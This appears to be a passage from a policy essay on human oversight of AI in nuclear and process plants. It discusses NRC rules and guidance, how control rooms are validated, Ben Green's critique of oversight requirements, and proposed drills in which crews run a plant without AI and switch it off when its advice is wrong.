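In the United States, much existing guidance assumes that people do the work. Nuclear Engineering International describes a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. Some guides imply that a technician or operator will carry out an action that an AI could perform. Most of the underlying regulations require the action without specifying who performs it. The study leaves open whether operators should still train on controls that an AI normally handles, and whether AI systems need a switch for handing control to operators. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills is a reason for operators to keep training on those controls.

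In November 2025, the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) page still listed further development of its AI regulatory framework as a task for the following year.

### Plants that depend on operators and plants that do not

In 2026 the NRC finalised 10 CFR Part 53, its rules for new kinds of reactors. The rules treat plants differently depending on whether they need operators to limit an accident. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" needs operators to interact with its systems in some way to reach a safe outcome, while a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can reach one through its own capabilities.

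The classification affects how much evidence about people the applicant must provide. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2024), draft guidance for the proposed version of the rule, describes how reviewers would adjust their reviews. If a reactor's safety functions hardly depend on people, the application can concentrate on analyses that support this. If they depend more on people, reviewers look for evidence that the necessary actions are feasible and reliable. The NRC expects that some new reactors may have no traditional control room and some may have no licensed operators.

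This is a better starting point than a general requirement for human oversight, because the company first has to establish whether safety depends on a person. If it does, the company has to support the claim with evidence about the particular actions involved. Otherwise, the company can leave the operator's response out of the safety case, and errors in operators' trust matter mainly for production.

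The approach has two limits. Analysts can show that a plant copes without operators only in the accidents they have considered, and an AI might cause one they have not. Operators can also defeat equipment that would have worked without them, as the Three Mile Island crew did when they cut back the emergency cooling. Bad advice from an AI could lead a crew to make the same kind of mistake. Reviewers of a self-reliant plant should therefore ask both whether it needs its operators' help and what harm they could do by following bad advice.

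The draft guidance also lists a requirement for direct indication of the status of safety equipment. Three Mile Island's operators had no such indication for the valve that stuck open. A company would struggle to argue that an AI's summary of plant conditions counts as direct indication, so the requirement could help preserve an independent source of information for people who oversee AI.

### Testing the whole control room

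Integrated system validation is the closest thing regulators have to proof that oversight works. The company tests the displays, procedures and training together, with the people who will use them. Crews work through a wide range of realistic scenarios, both normal and abnormal, while observers check whether workload, task performance and critical actions stay within acceptable limits. Morrow and Hughes Green describe this validation as the way applicants demonstrate that operators can perform effectively.

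Testing the whole control room suits AI because whether operators catch an AI's error depends on the combination of displays, procedures, training and available time, and the test can expose a weakness in any of these. But it tests oversight of the AI only if the AI is wrong in some of the scenarios.

Validation with a realistic number of crews can reveal a bad design, but it also cannot establish a low failure rate. Suppose six crews each face ten scenarios with wrong advice and catch all 60 errors. If the 60 results were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 5%, at 95% confidence. However, a crew that has just caught the AI in one mistake will probably watch it more closely afterwards. If only the first error for each crew counts, there are six successes out of six, and the upper limit rises to 39%.

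The timing of validation is also a problem, because companies normally validate a control room before the plant opens, when crews are still wary of the AI and have not spent a year watching it give good advice. The three nuclear regulators recommend guarding against complacency throughout a system's life. Companies could do this by repeating some of the validation scenarios every year or two with crews who have been using the AI on shift, and comparing the results with the original ones.

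Autonomous operation is harder still to validate. Morrow and Hughes Green point to two NRC research reports from 2026, one on operating reactors remotely and one on autonomous operation. The second defines the basic terms and examines how greater autonomy affects the need for new review guidance. NRC staff are still studying how autonomous systems change people's roles and developing the guidance reviewers will need.

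The difficulty of validation depends on what the company expects of its operators. If operators can only shut the reactor down, validators can test whether they recognise when to do so and act in time. In a highly autonomous plant, the company may also expect operators to intervene in conditions that nobody anticipated. Validators can surprise the crew with an unfamiliar fault, but only one the validators have thought of, and a crew that copes with several such faults may not cope with the next. For much the same reason, layer of protection analysis gives no credit for diagnosing novel faults.

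### Does requiring oversight excuse a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms, for instance in courts and welfare agencies. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies ask of them. Green argues that requiring this oversight can therefore do harm, because it gives officials false confidence in flawed algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

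Both parts of the argument apply to some extent in plants. In several of the experiments described earlier, people followed wrong advice that they had the means to reject. The Toledo refinery relied on an operator to respond to an alarm where it could have used an automatic control. A missing automatic safeguard is easier to overlook once a hazard study includes a human one. Similarly, in the Commission's grid example, the operator's presence is part of the reason the AI is excused from closer scrutiny.

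Hazardous plants already train, drill and test the people who oversee their equipment. Nuclear operators must qualify for the job and their performance remains under review afterwards, whereas a welfare officer who approves an algorithm's decisions may never learn which of them were wrong. In process plants, analysts who follow the rules for layer of protection analysis also want evidence before they count an operator's response as a safeguard.

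But so far the reply supports oversight of conventional equipment better than oversight of AI, because neither the 98 successful alarm drills nor the Halden procedure experiment exposed operators to false advice. Some companies also apply the rules loosely, as HSE's reviewers found after Buncefield. A company can answer Green with its training programme only if the programme includes the AI's mistakes and records how many the operators catch.

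Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed human oversight works, rather than simply remove the human. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that case before an agency adopts the system. Nuclear regulators already ask for similar justification and evidence for a new control room, so plants are better placed than most workplaces to meet Green's standard.

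### Proving that people can run the plant without AI

Another proposal would require a company to prove that its staff can run the plant safely without the AI, for example for 72 hours. Plans for AI failures often assume that operators will "switch to manual", but a newer operator may never have run the unit that way. The company would set a target for how quickly a crew must stabilise the unit, perhaps 30 minutes, and test crews against it in drills. It would also record how many mistakes crews make without the AI and what share of the staff has practised.

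The company would decide in advance when the AI must hand over control to people. Triggers could include lost sensor data, control actions that make the process swing back and forth, or a pressure approaching the shutdown limit. Console operators could also switch the AI off without its engineers' permission when its advice conflicted with what they saw. The AI would return first as an adviser, while people kept control and compared its suggestions with their own decisions. This would address the nuclear regulators' concern about when to give control back.

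The test's main advantage is that a company can run it without knowing the AI's error rate or inventing plausible mistakes for it. It also addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. The AI running ENEOS Materials' distillation column saves about 40% of the steam, but having operators run the column by hand for 72 hours a year at the old efficiency would raise annual steam use by only about half a percent. Plants where manual running would reduce output or make an upset more likely would lose more, and should begin on a simulator.

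The 72-hour figure should not apply everywhere. If operators can safely shut a unit down within an hour and leave it down, a company could reasonably require them to prove that instead. Long manual operation matters more where a shutdown is itself dangerous or where other people depend on the output, such as heating in winter.

Running a plant without AI is also a different skill from overseeing the AI. In an AI-off drill, the crew knows the AI is off, so a crew could pass the 72-hour test and still accept a bad recommendation later. Companies could test both skills in one exercise by having the AI give wrong advice on a simulator, without warning, and timing how long the crew takes to notice, switch the AI off and stabilise the plant.
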